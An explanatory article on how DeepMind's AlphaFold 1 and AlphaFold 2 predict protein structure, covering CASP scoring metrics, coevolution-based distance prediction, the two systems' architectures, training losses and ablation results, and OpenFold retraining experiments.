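# AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2: how DeepMind's systems predicted protein structure

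## Protein structure prediction and how it is scored

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, two neural-network systems from the London company DeepMind, came first in the field's blind prediction contest in 2018 and 2020. Both relied on biochemists' knowledge of protein chains, an earlier method for inferring a protein's shape from evolutionary data, and the contest itself, whose scoring rules were in place long before DeepMind entered.

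### The chain and its shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The gene for the protein sets their order. Biochemists call each unit in the chain a residue, and a typical protein has a few hundred. Along the backbone every residue contributes the same three atoms: a nitrogen, the alpha carbon (Cα), and a second carbon that bonds to the nitrogen of the next residue. What differs between the 20 kinds is the side chain, the group of atoms that hangs off Cα. Its first atom is the beta carbon (Cβ). (Glycine, the smallest amino acid, has only a hydrogen there, so programs usually fall back on its Cα.)

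Bond lengths and the angles between neighbouring bonds hardly vary from protein to protein, and the link between one residue and the next is flat and stiff. The backbone's shape therefore depends mainly on two rotations per residue, measured by the torsion angles φ (phi), around the bond from nitrogen to Cα, and ψ (psi), around the bond from Cα to the next carbon. A list of φ and ψ values nearly fixes the whole backbone, but an error of a few degrees halfway along the chain swings everything after it, so the far end can move a long way.

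Some stretches of the chain coil into α-helices, others line up side by side in β-sheets, and these pieces pack together into the full shape. Oily side chains are mostly in the interior, away from water, and charged ones are mostly on the surface. Long chains often form several domains, which are compact parts that fold more or less independently. A prediction can get the shape of every domain right and still position the domains wrongly relative to each other.

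A protein's shape determines what it can bind and which reactions it can speed up, so biologists want to know it, but measuring it is slow. For X-ray crystallography, they must get a vast number of copies of the protein to form a crystal, which is difficult with many proteins. They then record how the crystal scatters X-rays and work back to the positions of the atoms, but the recording lacks the phases of the waves, which they must recover some other way. Cryo-electron microscopy needs no crystal. It combines many thousands of noisy images of single frozen molecules, but it still requires a pure, stable sample and an expensive microscope. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) describe a cell-membrane receptor whose structure they could not solve for almost a decade, even with X-ray data, because they could not recover the phases.

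Protein sequences, by contrast, can be obtained cheaply from DNA. In January 2025, there were over 254 million known protein sequences and 230,444 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive, according to *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* (Hýsková, Maršálková and Šimeček, 2026). That is about one structure for every 1,100 sequences.

### Two questions under one name

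People use "the protein folding problem" for two questions. The first is which shape a given sequence folds into. It goes back to Christian Anfinsen, who showed in 1961 that the chain of a small enzyme, ribonuclease, can fold into its shape with no information beyond its own sequence (Rothman, 2023, *Starting at Go*). The second is how the chain reaches that shape. It goes back to Cyrus Levinthal, who pointed out that a chain has far too many possible shapes to try them one by one.

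*Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) gives the usual estimate that a chain of 100 residues has on the order of 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes. Three options per residue would produce about that many. A full search at ten trillion shapes a second would take about 10<sup>34</sup> seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds), yet many proteins fold within seconds.

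Levinthal concluded that each protein must follow a specific pathway. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, call that argument fallacious because the free energy falls progressively as the chain folds, which is enough to guide it, and because biochemists have made many artificial proteins that fold well without designing pathways for them. Whoever is right, it is possible to work out a protein's final structure without explaining how the chain reaches it. The first task is structure prediction, and "folding" is best kept for the physical process.

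### Physics and evolution

If the folded shape is the lowest-energy state that the chain can reach, as Anfinsen's result suggests, one can predict it by writing down the energy and looking for the minimum. Molecular dynamics searches by computing the force on every atom, moving each atom a tiny step, and repeating. In 1998 Duan and Kollman simulated microseconds of a 36-residue miniprotein's motion and saw it approach its natural shape, and in 2010 David Shaw's group folded several small proteins in simulations that covered milliseconds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences takes these runs as evidence that the formulas for the forces were good enough. The method required too much computing to be used on larger proteins.

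Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory, reduced the computation needed by building models from short fragments of known structures and ranking them with an energy function. The energy function had many false minima, so the search could still settle on an incorrect structure.

The other route relies on evolutionarily related proteins, which keep much the same shape even after their sequences have diverged so far that the relationship is hard to detect. If the PDB holds a structure for a relative of the target, that structure can serve as a template to copy and adjust. For a long time this was the only approach that worked reliably, but it doesn't help when no relative has a known structure.

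Sequences alone turn out to carry some of the missing information. The starting point is a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table with one row for each related protein, lined up so that matching positions share a column. Here are two columns from an invented family:

| Protein | Position 12 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|
| from species A | lysine (+) | glutamate (−) |
| from species B | lysine (+) | aspartate (−) |
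| from species C | glutamate (−) | lysine (+) |
| from species D | aspartate (−) | arginine (+) |

Suppose the residues at positions 12 and 47 touch in the folded protein, and their opposite charges attract. A mutation that flips the charge at position 12 makes them repel each other, which harms the protein. A second mutation that flips the charge at position 47 restores the attraction. Over millions of years, the lineages that survive tend to have both changes or neither. This pattern, called coevolution, is a sign that the two positions are close together in space, although 34 residues separate them along the chain.

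Two residues are typically defined as being in contact if their Cβ atoms lie less than 8 Å apart (AlQuraishi, 2019, *AlphaFold at CASP13*). An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. A contact map is a square grid with a row and a column for each residue, and each cell records whether that pair is in contact. Given enough correct entries, a program can look for a chain shape that satisfies them all.

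If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, even if they don't touch. Methods that looked at one pair of columns at a time could not tell these indirect correlations from direct contacts. From around 2010, researchers got much further with direct coupling analysis, which fits a single statistical model to all pairs at once, so that the links A–B and B–C can account for the correlation between A and C. However, coevolution methods need large and diverse alignments, often with 100,000 to a million sequences, according to AlQuraishi. The signal also reflects the protein family as a whole, so it offers little help with a newly designed protein or with the effect of a single mutation.

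### How CASP works

By the early 1990s several groups were reporting success at prediction, but some of them may have already known the structures they claimed to predict. To rule that out, John Moult and others set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not published, or are about to solve, and release only the sequences. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, research groups typically have three weeks to submit their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, knowing each group only by a number. Under the rules for the seventeenth round (CASP, 2026), assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge.

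The organisers sort targets by difficulty. Template-based modelling covers proteins with a recognisable relative in the PDB, and free modelling covers those with none. Intermediate classes cover proteins with remote or doubtful relatives. For the final scoring, the organisers often split a long protein into its domains. Free modelling is the real test of whether a method can predict a structure from its sequence. Lupas and colleagues judged the free-modelling entries in the first round to be essentially random. After the second round, one assessor joked that failure was no longer certain.

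### Three scores

To compare a model with the experimental structure, a program lays one on top of the other and measures how far apart the matching atoms are, usually the Cα atoms. The oldest summary of those distances is the root-mean-square deviation. For *n* atom pairs at distances *d<sub>i</sub>*,

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

A lower RMSD is better, and zero is a perfect match. Because RMSD squares the distances, a few badly placed residues can dominate the score. Suppose a 100-residue model is superimposed on the real structure using only its well-predicted part, and 95 residues are 0.8 Å off while a loose tail of five is 20 Å off. The RMSD is about 4.5 Å, which sounds mediocre even though the model is excellent nearly everywhere.

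CASP's main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), avoids this by counting residues instead of averaging distances. It takes the percentage of Cα atoms that lie within 1 Å of their experimental positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 Å, and averages the four:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

If 40% of the residues are within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 70. The model with the loose tail scores 95.

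Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in the 2020 round, give a rough guide to the scores. A largely random model scores around 20. At around 50, the overall fold is right, with the helices and sheets in about the right places and connected in the right order. At around 70, the course of the chain is also accurate locally, and above 80 the details are increasingly correct.

Researchers differ on the score at which a model begins to rival experiment. Lupas and colleagues put it above 95. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the organisers, put it at about 90, which corresponds to an RMSD of roughly 1.5 Å, because experimental structures contain errors of their own that make a perfect 100 very unlikely. The score measures only Cα atoms across the whole protein, so even a high-scoring model can have the side chains wrong at the site where a drug would bind.

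The TM-score (template modelling score) runs from 0 to 1. Zhang and Skolnick, in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*, designed it to remove the effect of protein size and to do without sharp cutoffs. For a protein of length *L*,

$$\text{TM} = \max\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}\right], \qquad d_0 = 1.24\sqrt[3]{L-15}-1.8$$

where the maximum is over all ways of superimposing the two structures. A residue in exactly the right place adds a full point to the sum, a residue at distance *d*<sub>0</sub> adds half a point, and one that is far off adds almost nothing. The yardstick *d*<sub>0</sub> grows with the protein: about 3.7 Å for 100 residues and 6.4 Å for 300. Xu and Zhang (2010), in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, found that pairs of proteins above 0.5 mostly share a fold and pairs below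 it mostly do not.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each of its layers takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes them on. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on examples with known answers (here, sequences whose structures are in the PDB), measures the error with a formula called the loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats these steps many times, a method called gradient descent.

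A convolutional layer, one of two kinds of layer that matter for AlphaFold, slides a small filter across a grid and applies the same weights at every position. Each output therefore depends only on nearby cells, and distant cells can affect each other only through many stacked layers. Engineers developed convolutional layers for images, and a contact map is a grid much like an image.

An attention layer works on a set of items, such as one list of numbers per residue. It computes a query, a key and a value from each list. To update a residue, it compares that residue's query with the keys of all the residues, turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Because the weights depend on the input, the layer can pass information from residue 47 to residue 12 in a single step in one protein and give that pair almost no weight in another.

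### The field before 2018

AlQuraishi describes ten years of relative stagnation in free modelling, which ended with CASP11 in 2014 and CASP12 in 2016. He credits coevolution methods and convolutional networks for the progress. Contact prediction followed a similar course. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, about 20% of the long-range contacts that methods predicted most confidently were correct, and this figure did not improve significantly from 2000 to 2014, even as sequence databases grew enormously. It reached just under 50% in 2016.

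Deep learning's role in the 2016 improvement in contact prediction is somewhat uncertain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the improvement to better classical statistics, specifically direct-coupling methods. AlQuraishi gives convolutional networks significant credit, but he adds that the group with the best structures that year did not use them extensively, and that the leading network for contacts was not yet fully connected to a program that builds structures. The better contact maps had only begun to improve predictions of three-dimensional structure. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the best predictions for targets without a template averaged a GDT score below 40 through CASP12, short of the level at which the fold is usually right.

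## AlphaFold 1: predicting distances and turning them into a structure

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, competing in the thirteenth round (CASP13) with AlphaFold 1. In this system, a neural network predicts how far apart the residues are, and a separate program then searches for a chain shape that fits the predictions. Senior, Evans and colleagues published the full method in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (2020), just over a year after the contest.

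### Why predict distances

AlphaFold 1 predicts a distogram (short for "distance histogram") rather than a contact map. For every pair of residues, it gives a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between their Cβ atoms. These ranges, or bins, run from 2 to 22 Å and are about 0.3 Å wide, and the last one also includes everything beyond 22 Å. A contact map with the usual cutoff of 8 Å marks a pair 9 Å apart and a pair 40 Å apart as not in contact, though the two distances limit the protein's shape very differently.

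The distogram contains the contact map, since adding up a pair's probabilities for distances below 8 Å gives the chance of a contact. It also gives a likely distance for pairs that don't touch, and the spread of the probabilities indicates how reliable that distance is. Senior and colleagues found that narrower distributions tended to be more accurate.

Distances also constrain each other in a way that contacts do not. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A is at most 10 Å from C. A complete table of exact distances fixes a shape, except that the shape and its mirror image have the same distances.

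Xu (2018), in *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, compared predicted distances with predicted contacts on 37 hard targets from the 2016 contest. Xu's program, RaptorX, found the right fold (a TM-score above 0.5) for 21 of them using distances and for 10 using contacts. Part of the gain may come from predicted torsion angles, which the distance version also used, but Xu found that these added only about 0.008 to the average TM-score.

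### The inputs and the network

For each target, AlphaFold 1 builds an MSA from a sequence database and computes statistics from it. Some describe single positions, such as how often each amino acid occurs there. Others describe pairs of positions and come from a Potts model, the kind of statistical model behind direct coupling analysis. Each position in an aligned sequence holds one of 22 symbols (the 20 amino acids, plus codes such as the one for a gap), so the Potts model assigns 22 × 22 = 484 numbers to each pair of positions, one for every combination of symbols. For positions 12 and 47 in the invented family above, the number for lysine with glutamate would be favourable and the number for lysine with lysine unfavourable.

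CCMpred, an earlier contact predictor, reduced these 484 numbers to a single coupling strength for each pair. DeepMind gave its network both the coupling strength and the raw numbers, so that the network could learn which combinations go with which distances.

The network depends heavily on the alignment features. In their slides for the CASP13 meeting, *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, Evans, Jumper and colleagues reported a test on 27 free-modelling domains from 2016. For a domain with L residues, they checked the L long-range contacts that the network predicted most confidently. Of these, 50.7% were correct, compared with 13.6% without the alignment features.

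The network is convolutional. Cell (*i*, *j*) of its grid holds the features of residue *i*, residue *j*, and the pair. The grid passes through 220 residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the grid it received. Adding the correction lets the training signal pass back through all 220 blocks without fading. Each block's filter reads nine cells in a 3 × 3 pattern. DeepMind spaced those cells 1, 2, 4 or 8 positions apart in successive blocks so that information crosses the grid quickly. The network has 21 million weights.

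A protein of 500 residues would need a grid of 250,000 cells, which takes a lot of memory. AlphaFold 1 therefore works on crops of 64 × 64 cells, each pairing 64 consecutive residues with another 64. The two stretches can come from opposite ends of the chain, so the network can still predict long-range distances. If it can tell that both stretches are helices, it can infer most of the distances in the crop from a single contact between them. Random cropping also turns one protein into thousands of training examples. To predict distances for a whole protein, the system averages the predictions from many overlapping crops and four separately trained networks.

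DeepMind trained the network on 29,427 domains from the PDB and held back 1,820 for testing. It kept all domains from the same evolutionary superfamily on the same side of the split, so the network could not do well on a test domain by reproducing a relative's structure. The loss was high whenever the network gave a low probability to the bin containing the true distance.

It is harder to establish what the network learned about proteins. Senior and colleagues traced which inputs most affected the predicted distance for five pairs of residues in one target. For the one pair that was not in contact, the most influential inputs came from residues that lie between the two in the predicted structure, even though the network receives no structure as input. They concluded that the network makes intermediate predictions and uses them to refine the final one. This is plausible, but the sample is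 small. In their 2019 report on the contest, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that it was not fully clear what such networks learn about protein architecture, and that it might not be possible to analyze this meaningfully.

### From probabilities to a potential

A distogram is not yet a structure, and the most likely distances for all the pairs will rarely fit together exactly in three dimensions. AlphaFold 1 turns the distogram into a potential, a function that gives any candidate shape a score, with lower scores for shapes that agree better with the predictions. Its main term is

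$$V_{\text{distance}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} \ln \frac{P(d_{ij} \mid \text{sequence, MSA})}{P_{\text{ref}}(d_{ij} \mid \text{length})}$$

where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between residues *i* and *j* in the candidate shape. The numerator is the distogram's probability for that distance. The denominator comes from a smaller network that DeepMind trained on the same structures without the sequence or the alignment. Its inputs are little more than the length of the protein and the positions of the two residues. Residues next to each other in the chain are close together in every protein, so a confident prediction that they are close carries no information about this particular one. Dividing by the reference probability removes that part of the prediction.

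As an example with invented numbers, suppose a candidate shape puts residues 12 and 47 exactly 6 Å apart. If the distogram gives that distance a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.05, the pair contributes −ln(0.30/0.05) = −ln 6, or about −1.8, which lowers the total. If the distogram gives it only 0.01, the pair contributes −ln(0.01/0.05) = ln 5, or about +1.6, and the shape would score better with the two residues at another distance. A protein of 155 residues has 11,935 pairs, so a few bad predictions have little effect on the total.

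The sum treats the pairs as independent, although they aren't. The network predicts a separate distribution for each pair, not a joint distribution for all of them, so the total is a score that works well rather than the true log-probability of the shape. To make the score smooth, DeepMind fitted a curve through the bins and kept the curve flat beyond 18 Å, because long distances are hard to predict.

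DeepMind added two more terms. The network also predicts a probability distribution for each residue's torsion angles φ and ψ, and the torsion term penalises unlikely angles. The clash term, which DeepMind took from Rosetta, penalises atoms that overlap. All three terms have equal weight, since no other weighting did noticeably better.

The potential resembles an energy function, but AlQuraishi points out that AlphaFold 1 builds a new potential for each target from that target's alignment, while physical energy functions, and Rosetta's, are supposed to apply to every protein. The lowest point of AlphaFold 1's potential lies close to the average fold of the protein's family.

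### Searching for the lowest score

A backbone of 155 residues has 310 torsion angles. Because the potential is a smooth function of these angles, a program can calculate how a slight turn of each one would change the potential, then turn them all a little to lower it. This is gradient descent again, applied to the angles of one protein instead of the network's weights.

The first runs start from angles drawn at random from the network's torsion predictions. After a few hundred steps, the shape settles into a local minimum, where no small change improves the score, so the program repeats the search many times and keeps a pool of the 20 best shapes. Once the pool is full, 90% of new runs start from one of those shapes, with random noise of 30° added to the backbone angles. The rest start from newly drawn angles. In CASP13, DeepMind did 5,000 runs per chain. After the search, Rosetta adds the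 side chains and makes small adjustments.

Older methods needed many thousands of random moves per attempt. They also usually cut long proteins into domains first, an error-prone step, whereas AlphaFold 1 folds the whole chain at once. The restarts from the pool raised the average TM-score on DeepMind's test proteins only slightly, from 0.636 to 0.641.

### Which parts mattered

Senior and colleagues removed parts of the potential one at a time and measured the average TM-score on 377 test domains. The complete potential scored about 0.64. Without the distance term, the score fell to 0.266, far too low for a correct fold. Removing the torsion, reference or clash term lowered the score only slightly. The final adjustment with Rosetta added 0.007.

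They also merged neighbouring bins to see how fine the distogram had to be. Accuracy dropped only when fewer than six bins were left. (Xu, who built structures in a different way, already saw a loss in going from 25 bins to 12.)

In the published ablation, the reference correction had only a small effect, at least on these test domains, which were easier than the ones in the contest. This is surprising because *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning* (Evans, Jumper and colleagues), DeepMind's other slides from the meeting, lists the correction as important in its conclusions, and AlQuraishi at first believed that it had a large impact. Nearly all of the system's accuracy came from the distance predictions.

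### Results at CASP13

AlphaFold 1 competed against 97 other groups. The organisers classed 43 domains as free modelling or close to it, of which 31 had no usable template and 12 were borderline. AlphaFold 1 reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43, and the next best group did so on 14.

The official ranking added up each group's z-scores over the targets. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a group's model lies above the average of all groups on the same target. In free modelling, AlphaFold 1 totalled 52.8 and the next group 36.6. With the borderline domains included, the totals were 68.3 and 48.2. The totals measure performance relative to other groups, so they don't show how accurate the models were. The abstract *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, gives an average GDT_TS of 61.4, with 11 of the 43 domains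 at 70 or above. So AlphaFold 1 usually got the fold right but often missed the local detail.

According to AlQuraishi, the academic Zhang group came first for proteins with a template. Senior and colleagues report that AlphaFold 1 ranked fourth in that category when groups were judged by their first model, and first when they were judged by the best of five. Either result is impressive because AlphaFold 1 used no templates.

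Gradient descent produced only part of these results. DeepMind began the contest with fragment assembly, the approach Rosetta uses, but generated the fragments with a second neural network. Midway through, the team discovered that plain gradient descent worked, and from target T0975 onwards it used a gradient descent structure as its first submission for each target. Fragment assembly continued to supply some of the other four submissions. When the team later ran gradient descent on the earlier targets, the method did better on average than fragment assembly in every category.

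DeepMind's slides also list what went wrong. The pipeline failed on a chain of 1,589 residues, which the team had to divide into domains by hand. The five models for a target were often similar even when wrong, so their agreement gave false confidence.

### How new it was

AlQuraishi traces AlphaFold 1's main ideas to the preceding decade of academic work on coevolution and convolutional networks. RaptorX also moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances, a step he considers one of the key ingredients, and Xu posted a paper on it shortly before the CASP13 results came out. AlQuraishi judged in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post he later turned into a journal letter, that Xu and DeepMind had probably reached the idea independently. Xu cites earlier attempts to predict distances, from the 1990s onwards, and a protein-specific distance potential from 2012.

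RaptorX reduces the predicted distribution to a mean and a standard deviation, sets lower and upper limits for the distance, and gives them to a program that crystallographers use to build structures. AlphaFold 1 keeps the whole distribution and minimises it directly. AlQuraishi credits DeepMind with this approach, the learned reference, and networks much deeper than earlier ones in the field. He guessed that about half of the improvement came from the simple ideas and half from network engineering.

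AlphaFold 1 predicted contacts only slightly better than RaptorX. *The whole is greater than its parts*, a later comparison on CASP13 targets, gives average accuracies of 84.9% and 82.2%. That difference can hardly explain AlphaFold 1's large lead in finished structures, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the rest of the predicted distance distribution and how DeepMind used it. However, the Zhang group came second in free modelling with ordinary yes-or-no contacts and a much more elaborate program for building structures. AlQuraishi thought that combining Xu's distances with Zhang's program might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, but the groups worked in secret between contests.

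He estimated that progress at CASP13 was roughly twice the recent rate. The runner-up improved on the previous contest by about as much as the trend predicted, and AlphaFold 1 added about the same amount again. He warned readers not to rely on the trend, because it is based on only three contests. Other groups were also improving. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best precision for long-range contacts rose to 70% in 2018, with several groups at about that level.

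### Limits of the design

Like other coevolution methods, AlphaFold 1 needs a good alignment. Its accuracy was much worse on targets with few related sequences, and AlQuraishi names T0998 as one where it did poorly. The network is also limited by its input, which consists of statistics that researchers chose in advance and a separate program computes, rather than the individual sequences. The Potts model describes the alignment only two positions at a time, and training cannot recover patterns that this summary leaves out.

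The other restriction is in the training objective. The loss compares predicted and true distances pair by pair, and gradient descent on the torsion angles happens afterwards, outside the network. If several slightly wrong distances combine to put a whole domain in the wrong place, the loss doesn't include that error in the structure, so the network isn't trained to reduce it. AlphaFold 2 later included errors in the finished structure in its training loss.

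## AlphaFold 2: how it works and how much was built in

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in CASP14 in 2020, keeps very little of AlphaFold 1. A single network takes the alignment as input and outputs the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens, without a separate search for a shape that fits. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) credit its accuracy to a design that builds in biological and physical knowledge of proteins. Later systems dropped much of that design and still work well, so it is unclear how much of the knowledge had to be built in.

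### The alignment and the table of pairs

AlphaFold 2 works on two tables. One is the alignment, with a list of numbers in every cell. The other has a cell for each pair of residues and stores the information the network has computed about their relative positions. This second table also includes the geometry of any templates.

The Evoformer, the largest part of the network, is a stack of 48 blocks with the same layout but different weights. In each block, one attention layer passes information along the rows of the alignment, between positions in the same protein. Another passes information down the columns, between related proteins at the same position. The block then updates the pair table. For example, to update the entry for positions 12 and 47, it multiplies the numbers in column 12 by those in column 47, row by row, and averages the products over all the rows. The result reflects which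 features occur together in the same protein, and coevolution appears in an alignment as this kind of pattern. DeepMind built in the idea that correlated columns are informative about pairs of residues, but the network learned which correlations matter during training. The pair table also influences which positions exchange information in the row attention.

The pair table also has to make geometric sense: the distances from residue *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j* limit the distance from *i* to *j*. A program that fills in the table one pair at a time will often break this rule. Each block therefore updates the cell for *i* and *j* using the other two sides of every triangle that the pair forms with a third residue *k*. The simpler of the two triangle updates has the form

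$$\text{update}_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}$$

where *a<sub>ik</sub>* and *b<sub>jk</sub>* are lists of numbers that the network computes from the cells for those pairs, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The other is an attention layer, in which the cell for *i* and *j* draws on the cells for *i* and every *k*, and the cell for *j* and *k* helps to set the weight.

Neither update enforces the triangle rule. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi notes that many groups, including his own, had tried to impose such constraints mathematically. DeepMind only made it easy for the related distances to influence each other.

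### From the tables to a structure

The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the nitrogen, Cα and carbon of each residue as a rigid triangle with its own rotation *R* and position *t*. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation, and eight rounds of updates with shared weights move them into place. Making the triangles rigid builds in the fact that bond lengths and angles hardly vary. The module doesn't force neighbouring residues to stay joined, so it can correct one part of the protein without moving everything after it in the chain. Only the last stage of training penalises broken bonds. Small extra networks predict the torsion angles of the side chains.

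The residues exchange information through invariant point attention. Leaving out constant factors, the weight that residue *i* gives to residue *j* is

$$w_{ij} \propto \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j + b_{ij} - \gamma \sum_p \left\lVert T_i \circ \vec{q}_i^{\,p} - T_j \circ \vec{k}_j^{\,p} \right\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is ordinary attention, and *b<sub>ij</sub>* comes from the pair table. For the third term, the network generates several points for each residue, relative to that residue's position and orientation, and the operation *T*∘*x* = *Rx* + *t* places them in a shared space. The weight falls as the points of *i* and *j* move apart, so nearby residues tend to exchange the most information. Rotating or shifting the whole protein does not change these distances, so the formula builds in the fact that a protein has no preferred position or direction in space.

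The main training loss is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE):

$$\text{FAPE} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{frames}} N_{\text{atoms}}} \sum_k \sum_i \min\left(d_{\max}, \left\lVert T_k^{-1} \circ \vec{x}_i - (T_k^{\text{true}})^{-1} \circ \vec{x}_i^{\text{true}} \right\rVert\right)$$

To compute this loss, the training program lines up the predicted and true structures on residue *k*, measures how far each atom *i* is from its true position, and caps that distance at *d*<sub>max</sub>. It then repeats this for every other residue and takes the average. An atom must be in the right place relative to every residue, so a misplaced domain now raises the loss directly. A mirror image also raises the loss because it puts atoms on the wrong side of each triangle, even though all its distances are right.

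AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back in as input and runs the whole network again, up to three more times. DeepMind calls this recycling. To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each block and got 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network reached the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it needed nearly all the blocks and rearranged the helices and sheets through many of them.

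### Training

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on PDB structures released by 30 April 2018, using crops of 256 residues and later 384. Training took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, followed by four days of fine-tuning. Besides FAPE, the loss included a distogram prediction and a fill-in task in which the network had to restore residues hidden or altered at random in the alignment. This task encourages the network to learn relationships between positions and between species, without DeepMind having to choose a statistic to measure them.

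DeepMind made extra training data through self-distillation. A first network, trained on the PDB, predicted structures for 355,993 sequences. DeepMind then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The new network received only part of each alignment, which made the earlier predictions hard to reproduce. Jumper and colleagues report that self-distillation improved accuracy considerably, although training on the PDB alone was enough for high accuracy.

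### The case for built-in knowledge

Jumper and colleagues argue that the geometric and physical bias of the components lets the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB". The slides for Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, describe how the team developed the design. After AlphaFold 1, the team worked on prediction without evolutionary data to learn how to build physics into a network. Around October 2018, it fed AlphaFold 1's distograms into an early structure module. The result was about 2 GDT points worse than AlphaFold 1, close enough to suggest that a network could produce structures directly. The team then started over on the evolutionary data, using row and column attention. This approach outperformed its earlier work almost immediately, and Jumper attributes the improvement to operations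 that match the scientific problem.

AlQuraishi, who reviewed the 2021 paper, found that careful design and software engineering had made brute-force computing unnecessary. He had expected DeepMind to have relied on it to get past some difficulties.

In ablation tests, Jumper and colleagues retrained the network with components removed and tested each version on 87 domains from CASP14 and 2,261 recent PDB chains with little template coverage. No single component explains the result. Networks with only one of the two triangle updates still produced accurate structures, though having both was better. Removing invariant point attention, which leaves the network to read the coordinates off a single list of numbers per residue, had so little effect that AlQuraishi called it shocking. But accuracy dropped considerably when the team removed both invariant point attention and recycling. Each can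 apparently do much of the other's refining, so removing only one understates its value. AlQuraishi says the network does almost as well without recycling if it keeps invariant point attention, but Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy".

The fill-in task matters most when the alignment has few sequences, and templates matter little unless the alignment is poor. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind encountered this limit on templates with LmrP, a protein that can open towards either side of the cell membrane. The team wanted a model of each state. When it supplied only templates of the second state, they had little effect on the prediction. The prediction followed the templates once the team had cut the alignment from 5,702 sequences to 30.

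Accuracy also depended on the sequence data. Jumper and colleagues rebuilt the CASP14 alignments without BFD, without MGnify, and without both. These are large databases that include sequences from environmental samples. Removing BFD lowered the average GDT score by 0.4 points, and removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, mostly because the predictions for a few targets got much worse.

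In his slides, Jumper answers the question of which parts mattered with "All of it". The ablations are consistent with many parts contributing, but not with each being indispensable.

### What the network learned from data

AlphaFold 2 also learns in training several things that earlier programs had specified. The clearest example is how it uses the alignment, which AlphaFold 1's network received only as summary statistics. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi points out that a network given the raw sequences, as AlphaFold 2's is, can learn patterns involving three or more positions and can learn to ignore unrelated sequences that the database search found by mistake.

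AlphaFold 2 also correctly forms the hydrogen bonds that hold helices and sheets together, although its loss has no term that scores them. Conventional physics is used only after the prediction, when a program adjusts the atoms with a standard force field to remove clashes and distorted bonds. This step doesn't improve accuracy. The physical knowledge built into the network is thus mostly geometry, and no part of the network calculates a physical energy.

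Even some of the built-in geometry may have been optional, since the network did nearly as well when invariant point attention was removed. This counts against *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* (2022), which credits the built-in treatment of rotations with freeing the network from having to learn it. Paper Notes' *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, a summary of a 2025 study, lists column attention and the transition layers as the most critical components in the Evoformer. The transition layers are small general-purpose networks that encode nothing about proteins.

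### Retraining on less data

If built-in knowledge makes learning efficient, the design should do well with few training examples. Ahdritz, Bouatta, AlQuraishi and colleagues tested this in *OpenFold* (2024). They trained OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2 that includes the training code DeepMind had not released, on random subsets of the PDB. They measured accuracy with lDDT-Cα, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby Cα atoms match the experimental ones. With the full training set, the score peaked at 0.83. With 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the data, it passed 0.81. With 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64, slightly above AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 at CASP13.

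Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole types of structure from the training data. Networks trained almost entirely on either helical proteins or proteins made of sheets still scored above 0.7 on domains that contain both. They infer that the network learns mainly from local patterns rather than complete folds.

These runs used no self-distillation, so the networks could not inherit anything from AlphaFold 2's predictions. (The main OpenFold model did. According to *OpenProteinSet*, which describes its training data, about 270,000 of its training structures came from the original AlphaFold 2.)

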